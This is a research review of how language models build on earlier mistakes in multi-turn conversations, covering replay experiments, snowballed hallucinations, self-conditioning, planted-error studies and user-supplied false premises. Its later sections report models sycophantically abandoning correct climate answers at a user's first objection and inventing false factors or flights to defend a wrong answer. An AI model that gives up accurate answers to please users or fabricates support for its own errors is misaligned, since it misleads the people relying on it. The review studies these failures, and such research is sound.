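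Li and colleagues also found no reliable sign inside the model of whether editing a reply would help. They examined Qwen3-14B, whose weights are public, and compared its internal state at the end of each later user message with and without the edit. Within the same conversation, helpful edits changed that state slightly more than edits that did nothing. But the model's attention to a reply, meaning the weight it gave that text when computing its next words, didn't indicate whether editing the reply would help. No internal measure gave the same result in all three kinds of task.

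### What a judge finds by reading the transcript

Chen and colleagues studied the same question by having GPT-4o read failed conversations. It traced 70 to 90 per cent of the failures to earlier replies. Some were propagated errors, which are factual or logical mistakes carried into the final reply. Others came from misleading context, where the earlier replies look correct but conflict with what the user says later. GPT-4o classed the remaining failures as local reasoning failures, such as losing sight of the question or making an arithmetic mistake in the last turn. When Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on two stronger models, o3 and GPT-5-mini, the share of failures traced to earlier replies was still over 70 per cent.

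In one of their examples of a propagated error, a user asks for the total cost of John's physical therapy and explains over several messages that it lasts six weeks, with two sessions a week of two hours each. Before the user gives the price, the model writes "if the insurance covers 80% of the total cost", although nobody has mentioned insurance. The user then gives the price, $125 an hour. The model correctly calculates 24 × 125 = 3,000, but it now states its earlier assumption about insurance as fact and answers $600.

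A reader can identify the cause in that case because the insurance has no other source in the conversation. The evidence is often weaker. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that no label based on a finished transcript can show whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it. The categories also overlap. "Three hours" fits the facts the user had given at the time but is wrong for the whole problem, so GPT-4o could reasonably label it as either misleading context or propagated error.

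Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested judges' labels against reruns. Their agents were language models fixing faults in software. For each step t of a failed run, they restarted the agent many times and estimated V(t), its chance of success if it continued from there. The loss at a step is then

Δ(t) = V(t − 1) − V(t).

In one run, a routine file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the program. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts from before the search and in none of 32 from after it.

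Four OpenAI models then read 47 failed runs and named the first mistake in each. Only 7 of their 188 answers pointed to the step where the agent's chance of success fell most, and at 66 per cent of the steps they named, it didn't fall. The two newest models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 runs that had succeeded. A human engineer who labelled some of the runs flagged only 1 in 10 of the successful ones. However, the chance of success didn't drop at 5 of the engineer's 10 labels that the researchers could check.

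Tracing is difficult partly because many failures had no single decisive step. In 30 of the 47 runs, the agent's chance of success fell gradually, with no step accounting for as much as half the drop. Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 restarts per run, and in simulations based on their data, even the full procedure found the exact step only 28 per cent of the time.

Their result doesn't overturn the 70 to 90 per cent, because naming one step out of sixty in a programming session is harder than saying whether a short conversation went wrong before its last turn. But it is a reason to check a judge before relying on its counts, and that check has to include conversations that ended well. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in correct customer-support runs and asked a small model to find them. When the model saw only the customer's request and the final reply,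 it flagged 34 to 76 per cent of the runs with certain faults, even though it could not have seen those faults because they had not changed the reply. When it saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all of those faults and none of 100 clean runs. So a judge can be accurate, but its hit rate means little without its false alarm rate. Chen and colleagues applied their three categories only to failures, so we don't know how often GPT-4o would have found an equally suspicious earlier reply in a conversation that ended correctly.

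Asking the model that made the mistake seems to work worse. Morosini, Sun and Perakis, whose flight example appeared earlier, compared that approach with a method that needs no replays. In a guessing game, each exchange leads the assistant to rule out some candidates. After a wrong guess, the method supposes in turn that each remaining possibility was the true target and notes which earlier interpretations would then have been wrong. The probability that interpretation i was wrong is

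c(i) = Σ b(x) × [1 − ℓ(i, x)],

where b(x) is the probability of target x, and ℓ(i, x) is 1 if interpretation i allows x and 0 if it excludes it. When Morosini and colleagues used these scores to choose what to check with the user, conversations recovered in 41 per cent fewer extra turns than when Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own interpretations. They suggest that the original misreading may also distort the model's diagnosis. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, however, and the method works only where someone can list everything the user might want.

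### Why the two pictures differ

An average gain of 0.027 and a share of 70 to 90 per cent can both be true because they measure different things. The gain is a net change over all conversations, including the many that had already ended well, while the share covers only failures. The nearest equivalent in Li and colleagues' results is the 51 per cent of failures that neutralisation rescued, which is much closer to Chen and colleagues' figure.

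Some of the remaining difference comes from which conversations the studies included. Chen and colleagues kept only problems that the model could usually solve in a single message, which removes most failures due to lack of ability. Li and colleagues' 595 failures include tasks that the model couldn't do in any form, and removing its earlier replies wouldn't help with those.

Neutralisation also discards useful content. If a reply contains both a false premise and a calculation that the model needs later, replacing the reply with filler removes both, and the final answer may stay wrong even though the premise caused the original failure. This biases the 51 per cent figure downward as an estimate of how many failures the earlier replies caused, while rescues by chance bias it upward.

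Both studies provide evidence that earlier replies contribute to many failures. The replay evidence is stronger because it comes from an intervention, and only the replay study shows that the same replies also prevent failures. Neither figure measures carried errors alone, because GPT-4o's share includes misleading context, and neutralisation can help by removing a false claim, a bad format or an irrelevant digression.

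Better edits could narrow this down. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish four kinds: correcting the error in place, inserting an error where there was none, substituting harmless text of the same length, and attributing the same words to a different speaker. Correcting in place is the most direct test of a suspected carried error because it keeps the useful parts of the reply. In the therapy example, an investigator would delete only the sentence about insurance. If the model then answers $3,000 in most runs, and $600 in most reruns of the unedited conversation, the invented insurance caused the error. Another option, from Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), is to have the same model regenerate the step many times and measure how the range of final outcomes shifts. A regenerated reply is more natural than filler, but it may repeat the mistake.

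### What replay cannot show

All these replays keep the user's messages fixed, but a real user who had received a different reply would often have written something else next. If the model had answered the first snowball question by asking whether any snowballs melt, it would have learned about the melting from the user's next message, and the rest of the conversation would have changed. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that their effects hold for the messages the simulated user happened to send.

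An error can also persist by influencing what the user asks next. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied chat systems that store facts from a conversation for later use, and separated the effect of errors in the stored facts from the effect of errors on later questions. The stored facts usually had the larger effect, and repairing them helped more than repairing the questions, but only repairing both removed nearly all of the error. Replaying a conversation with the user's messages unchanged leaves the error's influence on those messages in place.

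If the user in the acetic acid conversation had written, "I've added the 100 mmol. Will the pH hold?", neutralising the model's second reply would leave its wrong figure in the user's message. The user's actual message mentions no amount and describes a solution at pH 4.74, so even with its earlier replies removed, the model would probably say "yes" again. The final answer wouldn't change, and replaying the conversation would not reveal the error in the reply that led the user to add twice the correct amount of sodium hydroxide.

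## Why a model builds on its own earlier mistake

Replaying a conversation can show that a model's earlier replies led to a wrong answer, but it doesn't explain why the model kept relying on a mistake it could have corrected. The simplest explanation is that every step is another chance to go wrong, so long conversations contain more errors than short ones.

### The simple account and its limits

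Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what came before. Its chance of getting t steps right in a row is

P(all t steps right) = pᵗ.

To find how many steps it takes for this chance to fall to a half, set pᵗ = 0.5 and take logarithms:

t = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

If a model gets each step right with probability p = 0.99, its chance of having made no mistakes falls to about 50% after 69 steps. At p = 0.9 this takes 7 steps, and at p = 0.999 it takes 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this calculation to argue that a small gain in accuracy per step lets a model complete much longer tasks. The paper states that the calculation assumes the accuracy per step never changes and the model never corrects a mistake, so a single error ruins the task.

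Because the formula stops at the first error, it can't describe what happens afterwards. Suppose a model keeps a running total and gets 99 per cent of its additions right. Over 100 additions, it will make one mistake on average. But a total is right only if every addition up to that point was right, so the expected number of correct totals is

0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63.

The other 37 are wrong, except in the rare cases where two mistakes cancel out. The acetic acid conversation went wrong in the same way, starting from a single false premise.

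The formula also assumes that a mistake does not affect the accuracy of the next step. If errors in the context make further errors more likely, a conversation that has gone wrong once will contain more new mistakes than the formula predicts, in addition to the answers that the first mistake spoils.

### Hallucination snowballing: commitment or ignorance

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked whether models make false claims only when they lack the knowledge to avoid them. They gave ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

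- Is this number prime? The numbers were all primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the answer was always yes.
- Did any US senator represent this state and attend this college? The answer was always no.
- Given a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, can a traveller get from one named city to another? The answer was always no.

The researchers kept the correct answer the same within each set so that a wrong answer would need a specific false claim to support it, such as a claim about a factor, a senator or a flight. They could then check that claim.

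GPT-4 said that 9677 was not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is 9685, and 9677 is prime. When asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 said no.

ChatGPT answered an average of 39.87 per cent of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 answered 16.6 per cent. Zhang and colleagues then took the false claim from each wrong answer and asked the same model about it in a new session. ChatGPT recognised 67 per cent of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87 per cent. The researchers called this pattern hallucination snowballing, in which a model makes further false claims to support an earlier one, though it can recognise them as false when asked separately.

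Zhang and colleagues trace the pattern to the models answering before they worked through the problem. GPT-4 began with "yes" or "no" 95.67 per cent of the time, and ChatGPT 98.40 per cent. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and testing whether a large number is prime takes many steps in sequence. The researchers cite theoretical results suggesting that models of this type can't solve large enough prime or flight problems in a single step. The first word is therefore often little better than a guess. When a model has answered that a number is not prime, a factor would normally come next, so the model writes one even if the number is prime.

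On this account, a single reply contains two failures. The model wrongly answers "no" because it responds before working through the problem, and it then gives a false factor because it has committed to that answer. Ignorance doesn't explain the false factor well, because the model could reject it when it had no earlier answer to support. This suggests that letting a model work through the problem before it answers would do more to prevent such claims than giving it more facts.

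Adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions helped a lot. The models got all the senator questions right, and their error rates fell to 10 per cent or less on primes and 30 per cent or less on flights. But when GPT-4 still failed, its reasoning contained a snowballed claim about 95 per cent of the time. In one such chain, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left city E when there were only two, and then named a third that didn't exist.

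This evidence for commitment is weaker than it first appears. Checking a factor is easier than finding one, so a model that rejects 13 as a factor when asked may not have had that knowledge available while it was writing the explanation. A model that answered "no" to every question about factors would also reject every false factor it had given, so the rates of 67 and 87 per cent need to be compared with how often the model accepts true claims. Step-by-step reasoning gives the model more computation as well as delaying its commitment, so the improvement can't be credited to the delay alone. Zhang and colleagues present the pull towards consistency as a hypothesis.

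These results are now mainly of historical interest. Reasoning models work through a problem before they write the first word of the reply, which should prevent many errors like the one about 9677. The experiment looked at claims within a single reply, but an earlier reply in a conversation is just as fixed as that first "no", because the model can contradict it but can't take it back.

### Self-conditioning: errors that lead to more errors

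To find out whether mistakes make further mistakes more likely, Sinha and colleagues designed a task with very easy steps. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. The user then sent words, and the model replied with the running total of their values. In one example, "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, so the first reply is 57. The next message adds "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), so the total becomes −39. In the main experiment, each message contained one word, and the models had to answer without any written reasoning.

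Of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested, all but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first word. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of getting through 15 words without a mistake. The accuracy of individual additions also fell as the conversation went on, which the simple formula doesn't account for.

This decline could have come from the growing length of the conversation. To separate length from errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at the hundredth exchange. If every earlier total is correct, any decline since the first exchange must come from length, and any further decline as the share of wrong totals rises comes from the errors.

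They found both effects and named the second one self-conditioning. Larger models handled length much better. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at the hundredth exchange when the history was correct. But self-conditioning still lowered their accuracy as the share of planted errors rose.

Self-conditioning is different from carrying an error forward. Sinha and colleagues count a reply as correct if the model adds the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Their measure therefore counts only new mistakes, not inherited ones such as those in the acetic acid conversation. A real conversation can have both problems at once.

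There is some evidence of self-conditioning outside the laboratory task. Sinha and colleagues looked through another group's annotated records of failed agents for cases where the agent had repeated or built on its earlier mistakes. They estimate that about 20 per cent of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33 per cent on WebShop, an online shopping test, and 48 per cent on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. These estimates are judgements from transcripts, and the researchers acknowledge that deciding whether a step in such a task was correct is often subjective.

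### How far the thinking result reaches

When Sinha and colleagues switched on Qwen3's thinking mode, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at the hundredth exchange stayed about the same even when every earlier total was wrong.

There are two possible reasons why Qwen3 was less affected by its earlier mistakes. Its training with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, may have weakened its tendency to continue patterns in its context. Alternatively, the model may not have used its earlier answers. Its written thinking didn't refer back to them, and the software removes old thinking from the conversation before each new reply. The second reason has some experimental support, since removing older exchanges from the context also reduced the problem in Gemma3-12B, which has no thinking mode. Asking Gemma3 models to reason step by step didn't remove the problem.

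A running total is unusually easy for a model to work out without relying on its own earlier replies. The dictionary and all the words are still in the user's messages, so the model can add everything up again from the beginning. Starting afresh is much harder with a long program or a plan that the user has already approved. Even when starting afresh is possible, thinking doesn't always help. In the sharded test, the user's messages also contain everything the model needs, but the performance of the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 dropped about as much as that of the other models.

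Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Contextual Drag*. They tested 11 reasoning models, including Qwen3, on problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles. Each model attempted the problems from scratch and then again with one or two wrong solutions in the prompt. The wrong solutions came from the strongest open models on each task, and the prompt told the model to check each one before writing its own. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 13 problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each problem.

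| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.7 | 20.2 | 11.1 |

Both Qwen3 models scored more than 20 points lower when given a single wrong draft. The two proprietary models lost much less, though their small drops are uncertain because there were so few problems. On another competition, Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4 per cent with or without one wrong draft. Wrong drafts didn't always hurt the weaker models either. For example, Qwen3-8B did slightly better with them on one set of 16 problems.

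The drafts influenced the models' reasoning as well as their final answers. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Any solution can be drawn as a tree of operations, so Cheng and colleagues could measure how close two solutions were by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other. Solutions written after seeing a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written without it. Accuracy still fell substantially on most tasks when the models were told that the draft was wrong.

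Several differences could explain why Qwen3 resisted errors in the running total but not in these drafts. An earlier total is only a number, while a draft contains an argument that may look convincing. The mathematics is also harder than addition, and the prompt makes the model examine the draft, which it might otherwise ignore. Most of the drafts were also written by other models and presented as material to check, not as the model's own earlier replies.

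Cheng and colleagues did test one model, GPT-OSS-20B, on its own work. When it repeatedly revised its previous answer, its accuracy fell over successive rounds. When the model instead made independent attempts and the researchers took the most common answer, accuracy rose as they added attempts. So we can't assume a reasoning model is immune to its earlier mistakes. The Qwen3 result shows that thinking can remove the effect when the steps are simple and the model can easily recompute the answer.

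### Contextual inertia: keeping an answer whether or not it was sound

A model may also stay with its earlier approach after the user has given it a reason to change. *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, by Chen and colleagues, describes a user in a hurry whose assistant suggests a ride-hailing service. When the user then changes the budget, the assistant sticks to the idea of hiring a ride and suggests spending time looking for a carpool, even though the user is in a hurry. The paper calls this contextual inertia, meaning that a model keeps to an earlier line of reasoning whether or not it was sound.

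Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the logical structure and reasoning steps of each final answer with those of the reply just before it, and to rate the similarity as weak, moderate or strong. Most pairs were rated strongly similar, and the ratings had almost the same distribution in conversations that ended correctly as in those that ended wrongly. They conclude that models don't distinguish between earlier reasoning they should keep and reasoning they should abandon.

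That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows, because the researchers defined a good history as one that led to a correct final answer. Suppose a model notices and corrects half of its bad replies. Those conversations would end with correct answers and count as good histories, so the bad histories would contain only uncorrected mistakes. The bad histories would then show strong similarity even though the model often corrects itself. We should also expect some similarity between successive replies that address the same problem with only one detail changed.

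A better test is to plant an answer and see whether the model repeats it. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) does this with both wrong and right answers. The paper defines pigeonholing as any context that pushes a model into a narrow set of answers, including its own mistakes. In the test conversations, the user asks a question and the assistant gives a planted wrong answer. This exchange repeats up to ten times, with no feedback, before the user asks the question again.

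With two planted mistakes, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 43 problems about shapes fell from 45.6 to 16.6 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 64.9 to 38.1. Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell only from 84.6 to 79.3. Nam and colleagues report an average loss of 37 per cent relative to each model's original score. The average loss is about 20 percentage points, and Claude's loss was much smaller than average by either measure.

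Repeated mistakes lowered accuracy more than a single one did. Nam and colleagues tested three small open models on six sets of multiple-choice questions. One planted mistake lowered average accuracy by 10 to 42 per cent, depending on the model, and five lowered it by 24 to 62 per cent.

The models often repeated the exact mistake they had been shown. On a set of difficult science questions, the researchers planted one of the three wrong options at random, so a model choosing randomly among them would pick the planted one a third of the time. In seven small models, the planted option made up 45 to 87 per cent of wrong answers after two repetitions and 75 to 99 per cent after ten. Being able to answer a question beforehand did little to prevent errors. After planted mistakes, models could get questions wrong that they normally got right, which is hard to explain by a lack of knowledge.

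Earlier correct answers influenced the model in a similar way. In one programming puzzle, three cards lie in a row, and the program must determine whether at most one swap will put them in the order a, b, c. Claude Sonnet 4.6 normally wrote a program that counted the cards that were out of place. Nam and colleagues planted five earlier replies containing an unusual but valid program that looked up the answer for each possible order. All 50 of Claude's new attempts then used that program, compared with none before. This experiment, in which the researchers controlled the earlier answer, supports Chen and colleagues' claim that models hold on to both good and bad answers.

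The conversations in *Pigeonholing* are artificial in that a user who has received the same wrong answer five times will seldom ask the same question again without comment. A model might reasonably treat such a transcript as a set of examples to imitate. In most conversations the next question is different, and the danger is that the model will use its earlier wrong answer as a premise. Nam and colleagues measured how readily models repeat an answer, which may not predict how readily they build on one.

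They also compared how much models were influenced by their own supposed earlier replies and by the user. On 56 controversial claims, models gave the opposite of their usual opinion in 28 per cent of responses after it had appeared in their own earlier replies, and in 18 per cent after the user had stated it. Repetition could account for the difference, because the opposing opinion appeared in two earlier replies but only once from the user, so models may not defer more to themselves than to users.

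### History-Echoes and the internal state of the model

If earlier mistakes affect later answers, there should be some trace of this inside the model. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) looked for such a trace with a method they call History-Echoes. They studied refusal, sycophancy and hallucination, which they defined broadly as any wrong answer to a factual question. They tested three open models, including Qwen3-8B in thinking mode. For each pairing of model and question set, they ran 100 conversations of 20 turns, with similar questions placed next to each other.

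They first measured how often each behaviour continued from one reply to the next. For factual errors, the effect of the previous reply is

gap = P(wrong | previous answer wrong) − P(wrong | previous answer right).

The gap is zero if the previous answer makes no difference. Simhi and colleagues instead report the chance of staying wrong plus the chance of staying right, which equals 1 plus the gap. The table shows the two probabilities used to calculate the gap, averaged over the three models, for the original conversations and for a version with the questions in random order.

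| Question set | Order | Wrong after a wrong answer | Wrong after a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Similar questions together | 74% | 62% |
| Natural Questions | Random | 68% | 68% |
| TriviaQA | Similar questions together | 44% | 32% |
| TriviaQA | Random | 36% | 35% |

When similar questions were grouped together, a wrong answer was about 12 percentage points more likely after another wrong answer. Refusals persisted far more, with gaps of 57 and 59 points. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had gaps of 14 and 10 points on Natural Questions but only 2 and 4 points on TriviaQA.

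When the questions were shuffled, the gap for factual errors almost vanished. Simhi and colleagues take this to mean that earlier behaviour has less influence when the topic keeps changing. But clusters of hard questions would produce the same result, because shuffling breaks them up. Such clusters could also explain the runs of errors in *ThReadMed-QA*.

Simhi and colleagues tried to control for this by comparing the same question after different earlier replies, using Llama 3.1 8B. The gap for factual errors was then only about 3 points on both question sets, compared with 5 to 20 points for refusal and sycophancy. This comparison is better, but it covers one small model, and the conversations before each question still differed in other ways. The small gap suggests that getting one trivia question wrong has little effect on the next. That is consistent with larger effects in the planted-error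 experiments, where the model answered the same question again or continued a calculation.

The researchers then examined the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes while processing text. They averaged the states at the start of replies that showed a behaviour, did the same for replies that didn't, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was between 6 and 14 degrees for factual errors and between 34 and 67 degrees for refusal. Across all 18 combinations of model and question set, larger angles tended to go with greater persistence (rank correlation 0.78). Simhi and colleagues describe the model as geometrically trapped when the two averages are far apart, because it has further to move to change its behaviour.

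Their data give two reasons to doubt that this explains carried errors. Factual errors, the behaviour most relevant here, had both the smallest angles and the least persistence, so the trap was weakest for them. The angles also stayed about the same when the questions were in random order, although most of the persistence disappeared. A large separation inside the model therefore can't be enough to make a behaviour continue. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that they showed correlation, not causation.

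### Which explanations have causal evidence

Experiments provide good causal evidence that errors in the context lead to more errors. Sinha, Nam and Cheng, each working with colleagues, added mistakes to otherwise comparable prompts and saw accuracy fall. In the replay experiments, removing earlier replies from simulated conversations could fix failed answers. It is less clear why models respond to errors this way.

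One explanation is that a model's basic training teaches it to continue text with whatever seems most likely to come next, and a page with several wrong totals is more likely than a correct page to contain another wrong one. This fits experiments in which models copied both correct and incorrect answers, repetition strengthened the effect, and larger models were also affected.

Reasonable trust in earlier answers may contribute to the effect, but it can't fully explain it. Relying on an earlier answer is often sensible, since reusing a result saves work when the model has apparently solved the problem before. Such trust would also grow with repetition, because an answer that appears five times may seem well established. However, it should disappear when the prompt states that the answer is wrong, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiment much of the effect remained.

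The training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant may also add to the problem. Developers train assistants on coherent dialogues, in which speakers seldom retract something they said several messages ago, and people who rate replies may prefer consistency. This explanation is plausible, but these studies didn't test it. A direct test would give a model the same planted errors before and after its chat training. Nam and colleagues found that extra training on examples with planted mistakes made small models more resistant to them. Training can therefore change the behaviour, but this result doesn't show that ordinary chat training caused it.

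The evidence for an internal trap is correlational, and the replay study's search inside Qwen3-14B found no measure that reliably identified harmful replies. A causal test would change the hidden state partway through a conversation, leave the text unchanged, and check whether the model stopped repeating its mistake. Even a positive result wouldn't rule out the other explanations. The model computes its hidden state from the text of the conversation, so earlier errors could take effect through that state, whichever kind of training made the model sensitive to them.

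## When the wrong premise comes from the user

In the planted-error experiments, the mistake usually sat in the model's own earlier replies. Users make mistakes too, and a model that accepts one can build later answers on it in the same way. What the model does with a false statement depends partly on how the user presents it. In the acetic acid problem, a user might do any of the following:

- mention the error in passing: "Since acetic acid is a strong acid, how much sodium hydroxide do I need?"
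- state it as a belief: "I believe acetic acid is a strong acid. What pH should I expect?"
- repeat it after the model has disagreed: "No, it's a strong acid. Please recalculate."

When a user mentions a false claim in passing while asking about something else, the model can answer without considering whether the claim is true. If the user states the claim as a belief, the wording at least marks it as one person's opinion. If the user disputes the model's correct answer, the error enters the conversation only if the model gives in.

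### False equations in mathematics problems

In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) added wrong equations to 400 mathematics problems to measure the effect of errors mentioned in passing. GPT-4 wrote correct equations, and GPT-4o-mini then altered them to imitate common human mistakes, such as using the wrong operation or changing a number. The user's message presented the altered equation as "initial thoughts" about the problem.

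One problem concerns a canal whose cross-section is a trapezium, 14 metres wide at the top and 8 at the bottom, with an area of 550 square metres. Its depth is the area divided by the average width, 550 / 11 = 50 metres. The user suggests that the area equals the difference between the two widths times the depth, which would make the depth 550 / 6, or about 92 metres.

Feng and colleagues first ran each model without the equations and kept only the problems it solved. They then ran those problems again, with and without the false equation. The rerun without it provides the baseline that Li and colleagues' replays lacked. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for eight of the twelve models. The last three listed are reasoning models.

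| Model | No equation | False equation | False equation, told to correct errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.0 | 85.6 | 88.2 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 96.4 | 56.7 | 69.1 |
| Qwen2 72B | 95.2 | 73.5 | 74.9 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 76.9 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7 | 40.7 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 98.2 | 84.6 | 93.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 90.2 | 33.6 | 77.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 89.3 | 74.5 | 71.5 |

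Even when instructed to point out and correct the user's errors, the eight ordinary models lost between 10.02 and 72.20 per cent of their accuracy, and the four reasoning models lost between 4.30 and 19.97 per cent. These are relative losses, like Laban's 39 per cent. The instruction helped five of the ordinary models and made the other three worse.

The reassuring range for reasoning models applies only when someone has warned them. Without the warning, their losses ran from 6.62 to 62.78 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 did about as badly by default as when the researchers told it to follow everything the user said.

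The models often failed to correct the equation even when they tried. With the explicit instruction, ordinary models corrected it accurately in 48.25 per cent of cases. In another 34.75 per cent they attempted a correction but left an error in place or introduced a new one, and in 17 per cent they made no attempt. Without the instruction, they attempted a correction in only 14.5 per cent of cases.

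A model can solve a problem correctly without telling the user about the mistake. Without the instruction, GPT-4o-mini solved 85.6 per cent of the problems but tried to correct the equation in only 9.25 per cent of them. It must therefore have reached the right answer without challenging the user's equation in roughly three-quarters of cases. A user who gets the correct depth this way may still use the wrong formula for the next canal.

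Feng and colleagues conclude that models treat a user's false equation as an instruction to follow. Sometimes the user wants this, as when someone working in base 8 needs the model to accept that 7 + 1 = 10. They also trace the problem to instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to carry out users' requests. That is plausible, but all the models they compared had already gone through this training, so the comparison can't show where the behaviour began.

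### Why early correction works best

To find out what kind of correction helps, Feng and colleagues wrote the first step of the reasoning for three small Llama models. The step either corrected the equation, replaced it with another wrong one, or accepted it. The right correction raised accuracy from 38.3 to about 77 per cent in the 11B model and from 38.4 to about 71 per cent in the 3B model, but by only about 6 points in the 1B model. None of the three recovered its full accuracy, even when given the right equation.

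The researchers then inserted the proper correction at different points in reasoning that had started from the false equation. It helped most in the first tenth of the steps and less the later it came. For the smallest model, a correction after the first tenth could leave accuracy lower than no correction. Feng and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate and become hard to undo. By the middle of the canal problem, the model has already subtracted the widths and divided by 6, so it has to discard those results as well as the equation. Because the experiment changed the text directly, it is good evidence that timing matters. But it only tested corrections within one reply, and correcting an error several turns later may be harder or easier.

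Feng and colleagues used this result to fine-tune models, which means training finished models further. They trained GPT-4o-mini on 1,054 examples in which the first reasoning step corrected the user's equation. Its accuracy on problems with false equations rose from 85.64 to 95.11 per cent, and to 95.68 when it was also instructed to correct errors. With both the training and the instruction, it did almost as well on these problems as on those without false equations, where it scored 95.71. However, the original model had scored 98.03 on the problems without false equations, so the two measures together lowered accuracy there by about two points. Two other models improved less on problems with false equations. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, rose from 38.41 to 44.11 per cent.

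The tuned GPT-4o-mini attempted a correction every time, and about a fifth of its corrections were wrong. Every training example contained an error to correct, which may have taught the model to object even when nothing was wrong. The problems without false equations don't test for this, because the user suggested nothing in them. A fairer test would also give the tuned model correct equations and count how often it objected.

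### Beliefs stated in the first person

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can separate what a person believes from what is true. A question might read, "I believe that acetic acid is a strong acid. Do I believe that acetic acid is a strong acid?" The right answer is yes, because the question is about the belief. The 15 models tested confirmed false beliefs 54.4 per cent of the time when the user stated them in the first person and 80.7 per cent of the time when the beliefs belonged to someone else.

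The team later ran the 13,000-question test on 24 models and published the results in 2025 as *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*. When the user's belief was false, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2 to 64.4 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from over 90 to 14.4 per cent. According to Particle.news' *Stanford Study Finds Leading AI Models Fail to Distinguish Belief From Fact*, models were 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one, and the figure for models released before May 2024 was 38.6 per cent. Newer models scored about 91 per cent on plain questions of fact, compared with 84.8 and 71.5 per cent for older models on comparable tests. This gain in factual accuracy evidently didn't bring a similar improvement in acknowledging beliefs.

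A model can score low on this test without adopting the false belief. If it replies, "No, acetic acid is a weak acid," it fails the question but keeps the error out of the conversation. DeepSeek-R1 may have made opposite mistakes in the two experiments. It rarely confirmed that a user held a false belief, but it lost most of its accuracy when given false equations. The experiments may have tested different versions, but the contrast would make sense if a model is more likely to check a statement when the question is about that statement.

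A good reply would acknowledge the user's mistaken belief without calculating from it. If a user thinks acetic acid is a strong acid, the model needs to keep track of that belief, because it may lead the user to measure out twice the right amount of sodium hydroxide.

### Repeating a false claim after the model disagrees

A model that starts with the right answer can adopt the user's error if the user keeps objecting. Researchers use the term sycophancy for agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy.

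UNESCO and University College London tested how language models respond when users object to their answers. They presented the study, *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, at the COP31 climate conference on 16 November 2026, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). The project covered up to 33 models, but this test used 15. The researchers asked each model to assess common misconceptions, such as the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. A simulated user, who claimed to be a climate scientist, a policy adviser or a sceptic, then objected to the model's answer over several rounds with counterarguments. The Russian news report *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026) said the stated identity alone made no difference to accuracy, though press accounts differ on whether claimed expertise mattered.

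Models answered straightforward climate questions correctly about 90 per cent of the time, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users repeatedly disputed correct answers, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged*. All 15 models eventually accepted false claims, though the figures don't imply that any model gave up every correct answer.

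As IBTimes UK explains, eight in ten of the changed answers in the report changed at the first mild objection, such as "I don't think that's right". Most of the damage therefore came before the user had made much of an argument. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* misstates this figure, another of the report's that some coverage gets wrong. It describes models as moving away from correct facts eight times out of ten when users mildly disagreed. If that were true of all answers, accuracy would have fallen by some 70 points.

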